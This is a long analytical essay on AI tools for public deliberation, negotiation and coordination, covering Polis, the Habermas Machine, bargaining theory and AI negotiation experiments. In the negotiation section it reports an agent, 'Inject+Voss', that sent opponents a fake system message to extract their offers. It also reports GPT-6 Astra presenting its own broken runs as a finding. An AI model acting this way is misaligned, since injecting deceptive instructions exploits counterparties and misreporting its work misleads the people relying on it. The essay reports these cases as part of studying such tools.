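Polis starts each update of its opinion groups from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrive. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants. About three-quarters of the reports he could check showed only two groups. When he regrouped the final votes from scratch, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. He doesn't think his groups are more correct, but he advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting ends.

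Polis also influences which statements get votes. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of those available. Since 2018 the software has been designed to favour statements that people agree with, although a bug switched this off between March 2025 and July 2026. If two statements are equally divisive, one with ten agreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. More than four-fifths of the statements in Gelauff's data drew more agreement than disagreement, so an organiser who reports widespread agreement hasn't necessarily found anything unusual.

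### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two specially trained versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. It works as follows:

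1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. The second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging from that person's paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best candidates. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
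5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements. The participants rank those, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the machine's success. The Chinchilla version also seemed to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had no special training for the task. This is some evidence that targeted work can make a deliberation tool better than general models, though the comparison is from 2024 and current models may have caught up.

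The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest margin over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

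The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. After deliberation, this score rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the score by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no change. However, views converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from private mediation, whether the mediator is an AI or a human.

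The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as those of the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the statements written after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. The assembly had no expert testimony and no link to any government decision. They found some evidence that views moved in a common direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit, where people were more entrenched, didn't move.

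Some critics reject the goal of agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, while Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that technical solutions like this one can take the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

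Others worry that AI mediation leaves out contact between people. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed.

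Newer systems differ in whether people or AI representatives deliberate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI helps people examine their own views before they discuss a policy directly in groups of three, and 1,173 people completed the discussion. If they ask the AI for facts, it tells them to search for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because a faster mediator doesn't reduce the time people spend reading, writing and returning to the discussion.

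### What governments and companies have done

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks than mediation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, in which the most common uses were making sense of what people had written, answering their questions and translating.

A large exercise of this kind took place in early 2025 in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. According to the results page, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents took part and cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. Residents submitted 3,940 ideas through Polis, so the average participant voted on about 3 per cent of them. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit then sorted the ideas into topics. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that this took minutes instead of days or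 weeks, and that over half the ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them.

Volunteer groups then spent about a year combining the results with their own proposals. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) recommends nine priorities to the county's governing body. Some are fairly specific, such as a universal system for childcare and early education, but the first, to tell the area's story with "oneness", is less so. The AI saved at most a few weeks in a process that began in 2023.

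A deliberation in Taiwan seems to have led to a law much faster. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that in March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs asked citizens how to deal with deepfakes and false information online. The 447 participants met in small groups on Stanford's online platform. The ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* records a long discussion of how to balance self-regulation by large platforms with government oversight.

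Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the resulting policies and the rest could live with them. By Tang's account, rules on advertisements became law two months later, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. The citizens could only make recommendations, so politicians still had to pass the law. If the official figures are right, the fall in scams is evidence that the law worked. It is harder to say how much the deliberation sped up or changed the law, since the government was already looking for a solution.

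AI companies have also consulted the public. Meta's forum on AI chatbots involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Gelauff notes that Anthropic used Polis with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for language models. Both companies were free to decide what to do with the answers.

### Representativeness, manipulation and blandness

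Participants may not resemble the public. The organisers in Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, a rate below 1%, according to Participedia. Many Polis conversations rely on people following a link. Organisers can reduce the problem by selecting a balanced sample, as Tessler and colleagues did for their virtual assembly. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national successor to the Kentucky exercise, for which a pollster recruited about 2,500 Americans, drawn from every congressional district, and matched the sample to the population on age, race, party and education.

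Even with a balanced sample, an AI summary may neglect some participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and AI, and asked people whether they held a minority view. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that summaries can change with the order in which a model receives the opinions.

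The Habermas Machine's voting rule is a partial answer, because its designers can see and adjust how much weight each person gets. But this helps only if the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that it may do worse for people who write in non-standard English, and they suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The machine's good record with minorities also comes from groups of at most five, which have far fewer opinions to include.

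Manipulation can come from the organiser, the participants or the AI. Organisers in Gelauff's data wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted. The rejected statements had mostly drawn more passes than usual but not significantly more disagreement, so many may simply have been unclear or off-topic. But participants aren't told when an organiser rejects their statement, so they can't easily object.

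A few participants acting together can also change a Polis result. In the earlier example, suppose five more accounts join, all reject B and support C, and Polis puts them in a group of their own. B's score falls from 0.44 to 0.06 and C's from 0.38 to 0.33, which puts C ahead. Polis usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so one person could control all five accounts. Requiring a login or a personal invitation would make this harder, but fewer people might take part.

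When an AI mediator writes a statement for a large group, members may be unable to tell whether it reflects what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing a group of 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Anyone could check their own table's statement and follow it through the later stages. The researchers say this still needs testing in real settings.

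This method could make statements even blander, since each level may drop whatever some tables dislike. Tessler and colleagues worry that in large groups, a system that seeks endorsement will produce short statements with little substance. They didn't see this in small groups, where outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in practice and suggests scoring statements on how concrete they are as well as how many people agree with them.

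### Disputes with high stakes

Konya and colleagues worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group listed the lines it would not cross and the lines the others must not cross. Facilitators from both sides discussed one of these lines, which concerned justifying the October 7th attack. They agreed that it was unacceptable to call the attack morally right but acceptable to explain what caused it.

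About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. Algorithms, including the Community Notes formula, found statements with support on all sides, and GPT-4 turned these into clearer ones in a few hours. Konya and colleagues write that people can take months to do the same work. Representatives of each side reviewed the wording, and everyone voted on the final list, with no AI involved in the count. The researchers scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, so a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one.

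The participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group. They ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region, including a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion, which had the lowest support, at 84 per cent. These two statements are substantive, so people on opposite sides of a bitter divide can agree on more than platitudes.

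But the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, and nobody with the power to stop the war had to accept the result. A joint letter from American and Chinese AI safety researchers would be similar. It might show both governments that an agreement was possible, but they would still have to want one.

Organised interests would also behave differently from the people in these trials. Volunteers in the Habermas Machine experiments had little to gain by lying about their opinions. A company's lobbyist or a government's delegate might exaggerate every objection, and this could gain them influence because the machine tends to give dissenters extra weight after the critique stage. Delegates also have instructions, so they can't simply change their position after reading a good statement.

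The United Nations has found a more realistic use for such tools in official talks. Since 2020 it has run more than 60 mass online dialogues, some to support formal diplomacy, such as the ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Diplomats still do the bargaining, but they can learn within days what large numbers of people would accept. A government considering a pause in AI development could use the same method to learn which terms its public would support, provided it had recruited a balanced panel before the crisis began.

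## Tools for negotiation and agreement

People who deliberate may be content with any position they can all support, but negotiators have conflicting interests. Each may get better terms by hiding how little they would accept, so they can fail to agree even when a deal would leave everyone better off. AI tools could remove some, but not all, of the causes of this failure.

### Why parties miss good deals

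Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both know war will harm them. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. On average, war would leave the stronger state with 50 and the weaker one with 30, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

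Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still miss such a deal. One is that they have private information about their military strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misstate it. A strong state can get better terms by proving its strength, but it can't prove it by talking alone because a weak state would make the same claims.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. If the stronger state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war by next year, it could then demand at least 80 per cent of what is at stake, leaving its rival with at most 20. The rival can expect 30 per cent from fighting now, so it may attack even though both would prefer a lasting compromise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one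 state develops superintelligence.

AI can help more with the practical obstacles. In its March 2025 paper, Forethought points to negotiations with too little time, too many parties or too much confidential information. A negotiation over ten issues with three options each has 59,049 possible packages, and six parties can form 57 coalitions. Human negotiators can examine only a few of these. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI tools might find good agreements by rapidly simulating thousands of hours of negotiation.

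Suppose two AI companies are negotiating joint safety rules and disagree about how inspections should work and when the rules should start. Company A assigns 8 points to getting its way on inspections and 2 to getting its way on the start date. Company B assigns them 3 and 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If A decides the inspections and B decides the date, A gets 8 and B gets 7. People can easily find this trade when there are two issues, but they may well miss similar trades when there are ten.

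AI also makes it practical to negotiate deals that are too small to justify a person's time. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

### A limit that speed can't remove

The search for packages works only if the parties report their priorities honestly. Company B might exaggerate how much it cares about inspections so that it could demand something in return for conceding on them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this kind of problem limits every possible way of bargaining.

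In the simplest example, a seller has one object. The seller's cost, c, and the buyer's value, v, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party knows only its own number. If they traded whenever v was higher than c, the average gain would be 1/6. No bargaining procedure can achieve this if both parties act in their own interest, either can refuse to take part, and nobody subsidises the deal.

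The reason is that buyers and sellers must do at least as well by being honest as by misstating their values. If every worthwhile trade took place, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v. To stop buyers from understating their value, the procedure would have to give each one an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers would also need an average gain of at least 1/6. But trade creates an average gain of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to pay the rest.

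The best procedure that meets these conditions allows a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The difference d between value and cost has density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the ideal. The procedure blocks the 44 per cent or so of worthwhile trades that would gain the least.

This result occurs in a simple game where both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values the item at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a joint gain of 0.2.

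A faster or cleverer mediator can't do better, because the proof covers any set of rules, including those that let a mediator hear both sides in private or allow thousands of rounds of negotiation. Even a crude method comes fairly close to the limit. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculate that a fixed price of 1/2, which each party can only accept or refuse, yields an average gain of 1/8, or 75 per cent of the ideal.

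The loss can be larger when values and costs follow other patterns. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the ideal gain, and that no higher guarantee is possible. These results are about selling a single object, so 84 per cent is not a forecast for arms control. They also assume that the parties will lie when lying benefits them. Honest AI agents could do better, but their owners could still give them false information.

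### If a trusted system can check

The limit disappears if a trusted system can verify both the cost, c, and the value, v. It can then arrange a trade whenever v is higher than c, set the price halfway between them, and achieve the full average gain of 1/6. Neither party can gain by lying, because the system would detect the lie.

The system could make every worthwhile trade happen by verifying only the seller's cost and setting the price equal to it, because the buyer would accept whenever the object was worth more. But the buyer would then gain 1/6 on average, and the seller would gain nothing. A party therefore has good reason to refuse inspection unless the other side accepts it too.

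Some claims are also much easier to check than others. An AI system with access to a company's accounts or a government's data centres could verify production costs or count chips, but no document proves how much hardship a leader would accept before giving in. An AI checker would therefore help more with strength than with willingness to fight, the two kinds of private information in Fearon's account.

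### How confidential mediation would work

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system with an AI agent for each party and a neutral AI mediator:

1. Each party briefs its own agent, which reads the relevant documents and asks about priorities that remain unclear.
2. The agents, or the parties themselves, give the mediator private information that it mustn't pass on.
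3. The mediator searches for packages that every party is likely to approve of and proposes them to the agents.
4. An agent goes back to its party if something important comes up and it isn't confident about what the party would want.
5. Each party receives a proposal, with an explanation of the trade-offs and of how hard it would be to get more, and decides whether to accept.

A trusted third party would run the mediator. If the stakes were high, the negotiating parties might instead insist on published code and cryptographic security. Forethought accepts that the impossibility results apply to its design, and that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It hopes to make such opportunities rare or hard to recognise, or to keep the gains small.

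Forethought says that high-stakes negotiations need security that doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably serve a person's deeper interests instead of telling them what they want to hear. It suggests starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as where to set the office thermostat. Work on tools for diplomats has begun too. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* covers the launch of MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center to design and prototype AI tools for diplomacy and negotiation.

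*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) provides some evidence that AI agents get better results when they negotiate through a structured protocol than when they simply chat. It also warns that results in this field can change with the choice of model and the setup.

### What AI negotiators have done so far

The largest experiment is a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025 (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI agents. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The whole competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

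Agents with friendly, empathetic instructions did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, but they earned slightly less per deal. Assertive agents got better terms but reached agreement less often. Participants wrote their own instructions, so friendly agents may have done well partly because their instructions were also better in other ways.

The winning agent prepared carefully before each negotiation and hid its reasoning from the other side. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system message that asked them to list their opening, middle and final offers and assured them that the agent couldn't see the answers. This trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, though it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponent satisfaction. An agent that falls for this trick would be bad at keeping a government's secrets. Newer models may be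 harder to fool, but the tricks may also improve.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared AI agents with a mathematical ideal in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the state of demand negotiated with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, before any cost of delay. The Myerson-Satterthwaite limit doesn't apply here, because only the buyer had private information.

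The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the ideal solution. Liang and Xu estimate that this delay would reduce the possible gain by 21 to 34 per cent, but they describe the estimate as a stress test. Extra rounds between AI agents may take only seconds, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

Mistakes by weak models are a more serious problem. In Liang and Xu's lowest tier of models, 19.2 per cent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the best models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 for someone who hoped to spend $500. Ordinary software could block many of these deals by checking each offer against a fixed limit, and in Forethought's design, the people involved could still reject them.

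In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee had a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated for a week without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought a user a snowboard he already owned. Of the participants who answered, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

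### Whether stronger agents win

Anthropic also ran three copies of this market, and in two of them it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences given the median price of $12. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals. The goods in these two markets never changed hands, but participants didn't know that when they rated the results.

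People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. A government or company therefore can't rely on its own satisfaction to judge whether its agent is losing.

Liang and Xu found a similar advantage for the stronger model when both models came from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the joint gain, while a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent. But general ability didn't reliably predict who would win between models from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models.

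Instructions can matter even more. In Liang and Xu's experiments, each agent's announced patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain. An owner can set this patience at any level, regardless of how much a delay would actually harm them. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the seller's asking price.

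Rival states would therefore have reason to worry about whose model was better, and the weaker side might refuse to use AI agents at all. Giving both sides the same model would remove one source of advantage, but it wouldn't help a side with little bargaining power. Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it.

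### Making agreements last

A good mediator doesn't solve the commitment problem. Companies can usually rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but they avoid some contracts because a dispute could be expensive. Forethought proposes AI arbitrators that would hear private evidence from both sides, explain their decisions and release money held in escrow. The losing side could pay for a human review or go to court. States can't rely on courts in the same way, because no higher authority can force a great power to obey a ruling.

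Verification would help states more, by making it harder to cheat in secret. In Forethought's design, an AI auditor would inspect one side's records to answer questions the parties had agreed on beforehand, report how complete its access seemed, and then delete the data. If the auditor caught cheating early, the other side could respond before the cheater gained much. But the growing state in the earlier example has nothing to hide, and inspecting it wouldn't stop it from using its new strength next year. The agreement would have to limit its growth, for example by capping the computing power used to train AI, and the auditor would check that the state kept to the cap. The auditor would also have to recognise fake records, and Forethought considers it one of the hardest of its coordination tools to build.

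### The danger of collusion

These tools could also help cartels, which have the same problems as other negotiators. Members know their own costs better than their partners do, and each can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price. A confidential mediator could help them divide the market, and an AI auditor could catch members who cheat. Forethought itself warns that these tools could enable price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, and that AI companies might use them to collude against everyone else.

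Plotters also need to find one another without alerting the authorities. Suppose a coup needs ten recruits, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The plot then has a 35 per cent chance of staying secret. If an AI matchmaking tool cut each recruit's chance of reporting to 2 per cent by privately identifying people who were likely to agree, the chance of secrecy would rise to 82 per cent. The same tool could help dissidents find one another under a dictatorship.

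Forethought expects some coordination tools to do more good than harm. Small groups with clear shared interests can already act together fairly easily, so large groups might have more to gain from tools that make coordination easier. They could use them to resist cartels and coups, and perhaps to slow a dangerous AI race. As with claim checkers, Forethought wants careful builders to start early because somebody will almost inevitably build these tools.

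Forethought therefore recommends speeding up "defence-favoured" designs instead of coordination technology in general. Its safest examples are open facilitation and widely available tools that look for weaknesses in an institution's rules. But Forethought isn't yet confident about which designs are best, and says it hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. It also expects that wealthy groups may benefit first, because some of these tools could need a lot of computing power.

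The safest tools do the least to overcome the obstacles Fearon identified. Rivals who need to prove something without revealing their secrets need confidential mediation and verification, which are also the tools most useful to conspirators. One compromise would be a mediator that keeps each party's information secret but publishes the final agreement. Two AI companies could publish a deal to delay a dangerous model, but a price-fixing deal would be unlikely to survive publication. Conspirators would look for a mediator without this rule, so the compromise works only while secure mediators are hard to build or copy.

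## Whether the tools would arrive in time anyway

AI companies are spending billions to make their models reason better, and some customers will pay for forecasting, claim-checking and negotiation tools built on those models. If good tools would reach decision makers in time anyway, philanthropists who fund them achieve very little. 80,000 Hours concedes that this will be true of some of the work.

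The worry is that companies may build the tools themselves, funded projects may displace commercial ones, new models may make today's methods useless, and AI may later repeat today's work at almost no cost.

### Commercial demand and displacement

80,000 Hours thinks that companies may well build advanced forecasting systems for profitable uses such as financial trading, but sees much less demand for predicting other things or for reasoning about ethics. A new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis fits this view. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that it covers the fields where they think the best models are most valuable, including finance, law and quantitative trading (trading on mathematical models). They deliberately left out government. They add that many tasks already can't justify the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable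 5.2. This is one firm's opinion, but it suggests that companies won't design their first tools for government.

Trading systems may not help other users much either. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only the prices it predicted. A government would also need the reasoning, so someone would have to find a way to extract and check it.

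Companies may also be slow to sell tools they could already build. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. The underlying technology worked by the mid-2000s, but the covid vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is a little unfair, since nobody could have made a covid vaccine before covid. But Forethought is "pretty confident" that developers could use current models to build a number of very useful epistemic tools that nobody has built yet.

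A funded project can also drive out a commercial one. Suppose a large company will release a claim checker in 24 months, a start-up would release one in 20, and a charity releases one in 18. If the start-up then gives up, the charity may believe it has gained six months on the large company, but it has gained only two months because the start-up would otherwise have released its tool at 20 months.

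Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and a tool could do a lot of good in that time. Funders can also choose tools that companies have little reason to build. A successful demonstration may attract companies instead of driving them away. A start-up has most reason to give up when a free product competes for its customers, so a charity that publishes a dataset or benchmark probably discourages fewer companies than one that gives away a finished tool.

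### Obsolete methods and cheap repetition

Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and Forethought accepts that something similar could happen to current work on AI tools. It suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and building things that will last, such as datasets. Finnveden adds that people keep their skills when a tool they built becomes obsolete, so they may be able to improve later models faster.

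Even work that stays useful may soon be much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Suppose a project that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000 in 18 months. Funding it now makes sense only if having the tool 18 months earlier is worth at least $900,000. If the tool might help prevent a catastrophe in those 18 months, having it early could easily be worth that much. If the danger is ten years away, it would be better to wait and fund ten such tools with the same $1 million.

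Forethought expects AI to take longer to automate work that needs human input or experiments on living things. So a team that spends a year learning what officials need, or collecting experts' judgements, will have information that later AI systems can't quickly reproduce.

### How quickly a lead fades

These effects can shrink a lead after a team has gained it. A simple way to model this is

L(t) = L₀ × e^(−t/τ)

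where L₀ is the original lead, t is the time since the team gained it, and τ is the time constant, which is how long the lead takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size.

Suppose a team gets six months ahead of where its field would otherwise be, and this lead decays with a time constant of 12 months. If the tool needs another 18 months of progress before a government can rely on it, the lead will have shrunk by then to 6 × e^(−1.5), or about 1.3 months.

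The earlier timing model shows how much the remaining lead helps. Without any lead, the tool arrives an average of 6 months after the dangerous capability, with a standard deviation of 12 months, so it again has a 31 per cent chance of coming first. All these figures are illustrative.

| Months until the tool is good enough | Lead remaining (months) | Chance the tool comes first | Gain (percentage points) |
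|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 50% | 19 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 42% | 11 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 38% | 7 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 35% | 4 |
| 36 | 0.3 | 32% | 1 |

Fading therefore removes about four-fifths of the benefit over 18 months. The same lead is worth much more if the team gains it shortly before people need the tool. This is a reason for funders to keep some money and skilled people available, so they can act quickly when a new model makes a tool possible.

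Continued work can keep a lead from disappearing. If a team adds a quarter of a month of lead every month, its lead settles at 0.25 × 12, or three months, which is worth about 9 points. Early success might also bring in investment and knowledge that speed up the next advance, as 80,000 Hours hopes. The simple model leaves this out, so it may be too pessimistic for tools that attract followers.

There is very little evidence about the real time constant. Alexander roughly estimated specialised forecasters' lead at nine months in July 2026 and six in November, which would imply a time constant of about ten months. But specialists kept improving their systems over that period, so an unmaintained system would presumably lose its lead faster.

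### Whether general progress favours building over understanding

Even if general models overtake specialised tools, they may improve faster at some tasks than at others. If Finnveden is right that AI gets clearer feedback from building technology than from understanding the world, general progress could produce systems that excel at designing new technology before it produces systems that give good advice on what to do about it.

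Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but were worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

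The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. In one example of what went wrong from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An AI adviser that made this mistake in a policy trial could persuade a ministry to abandon a policy that works.

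In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee good work on open-ended tasks, which gives Finnveden's argument some support.

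The same results also support the objection. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude improved by 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's new version was no better than its previous one. Few charities could match that gain, and Anthropic's customers got it without philanthropic help.

How well AI does a task doesn't depend simply on whether the task involves understanding or building. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Both kinds of work are part of building AI, and programmers can usually test their code. Forecasting is a form of understanding, yet AI systems now roughly match teams of top human forecasters on short-term questions.

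Whether a task gives quick, clear feedback seems to predict AI progress better than its subject does. Forecasts about the next few months can be scored clearly, as can games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. Models have improved less reliably at tasks with no quick score, such as deciding which experiment to run or what a surprising result means. Epoch's 11 tasks are too few to settle this, and none concerned diplomacy or government policy.

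General AI progress will therefore probably produce good short-term forecasts without much help. It is less certain to produce good judgements about whether a policy's assumptions make sense, or what might happen in ten years. The same obstacle makes those judgements harder to improve deliberately, so a funder who chooses to work on them will face less competition but a greater chance of failure.

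### What stays scarce when AI does the research

Automated research and development could produce many of these tools quickly. According to Forethought, the quality of AI models was the main limit on epistemic tools until about two years ago, and the main limit now is whether anyone puts serious effort into developing them. As AI takes over more of that work, the limits are more likely to be computing power, people's trust, and ground truth.

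Suppose a claim checker takes 12 months to produce. Design and coding take eight months, experts need two months to judge its answers, and a trial with users takes another two. If AI makes design and coding ten times as fast, that part takes 0.8 months and the whole project takes 4.8. Hiring more programmers could then save less than a month, while halving the time needed for the experts and the trial would save two. These numbers are invented, but in any project where AI speeds up only some steps, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time.

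In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. The agents did little high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

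The agents are improving quickly. EconoTimes reported that they finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Over the same period, their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. METR also estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The task had an obvious measure of success, so the gain might be smaller for work without one, such as designing a tool for diplomats.

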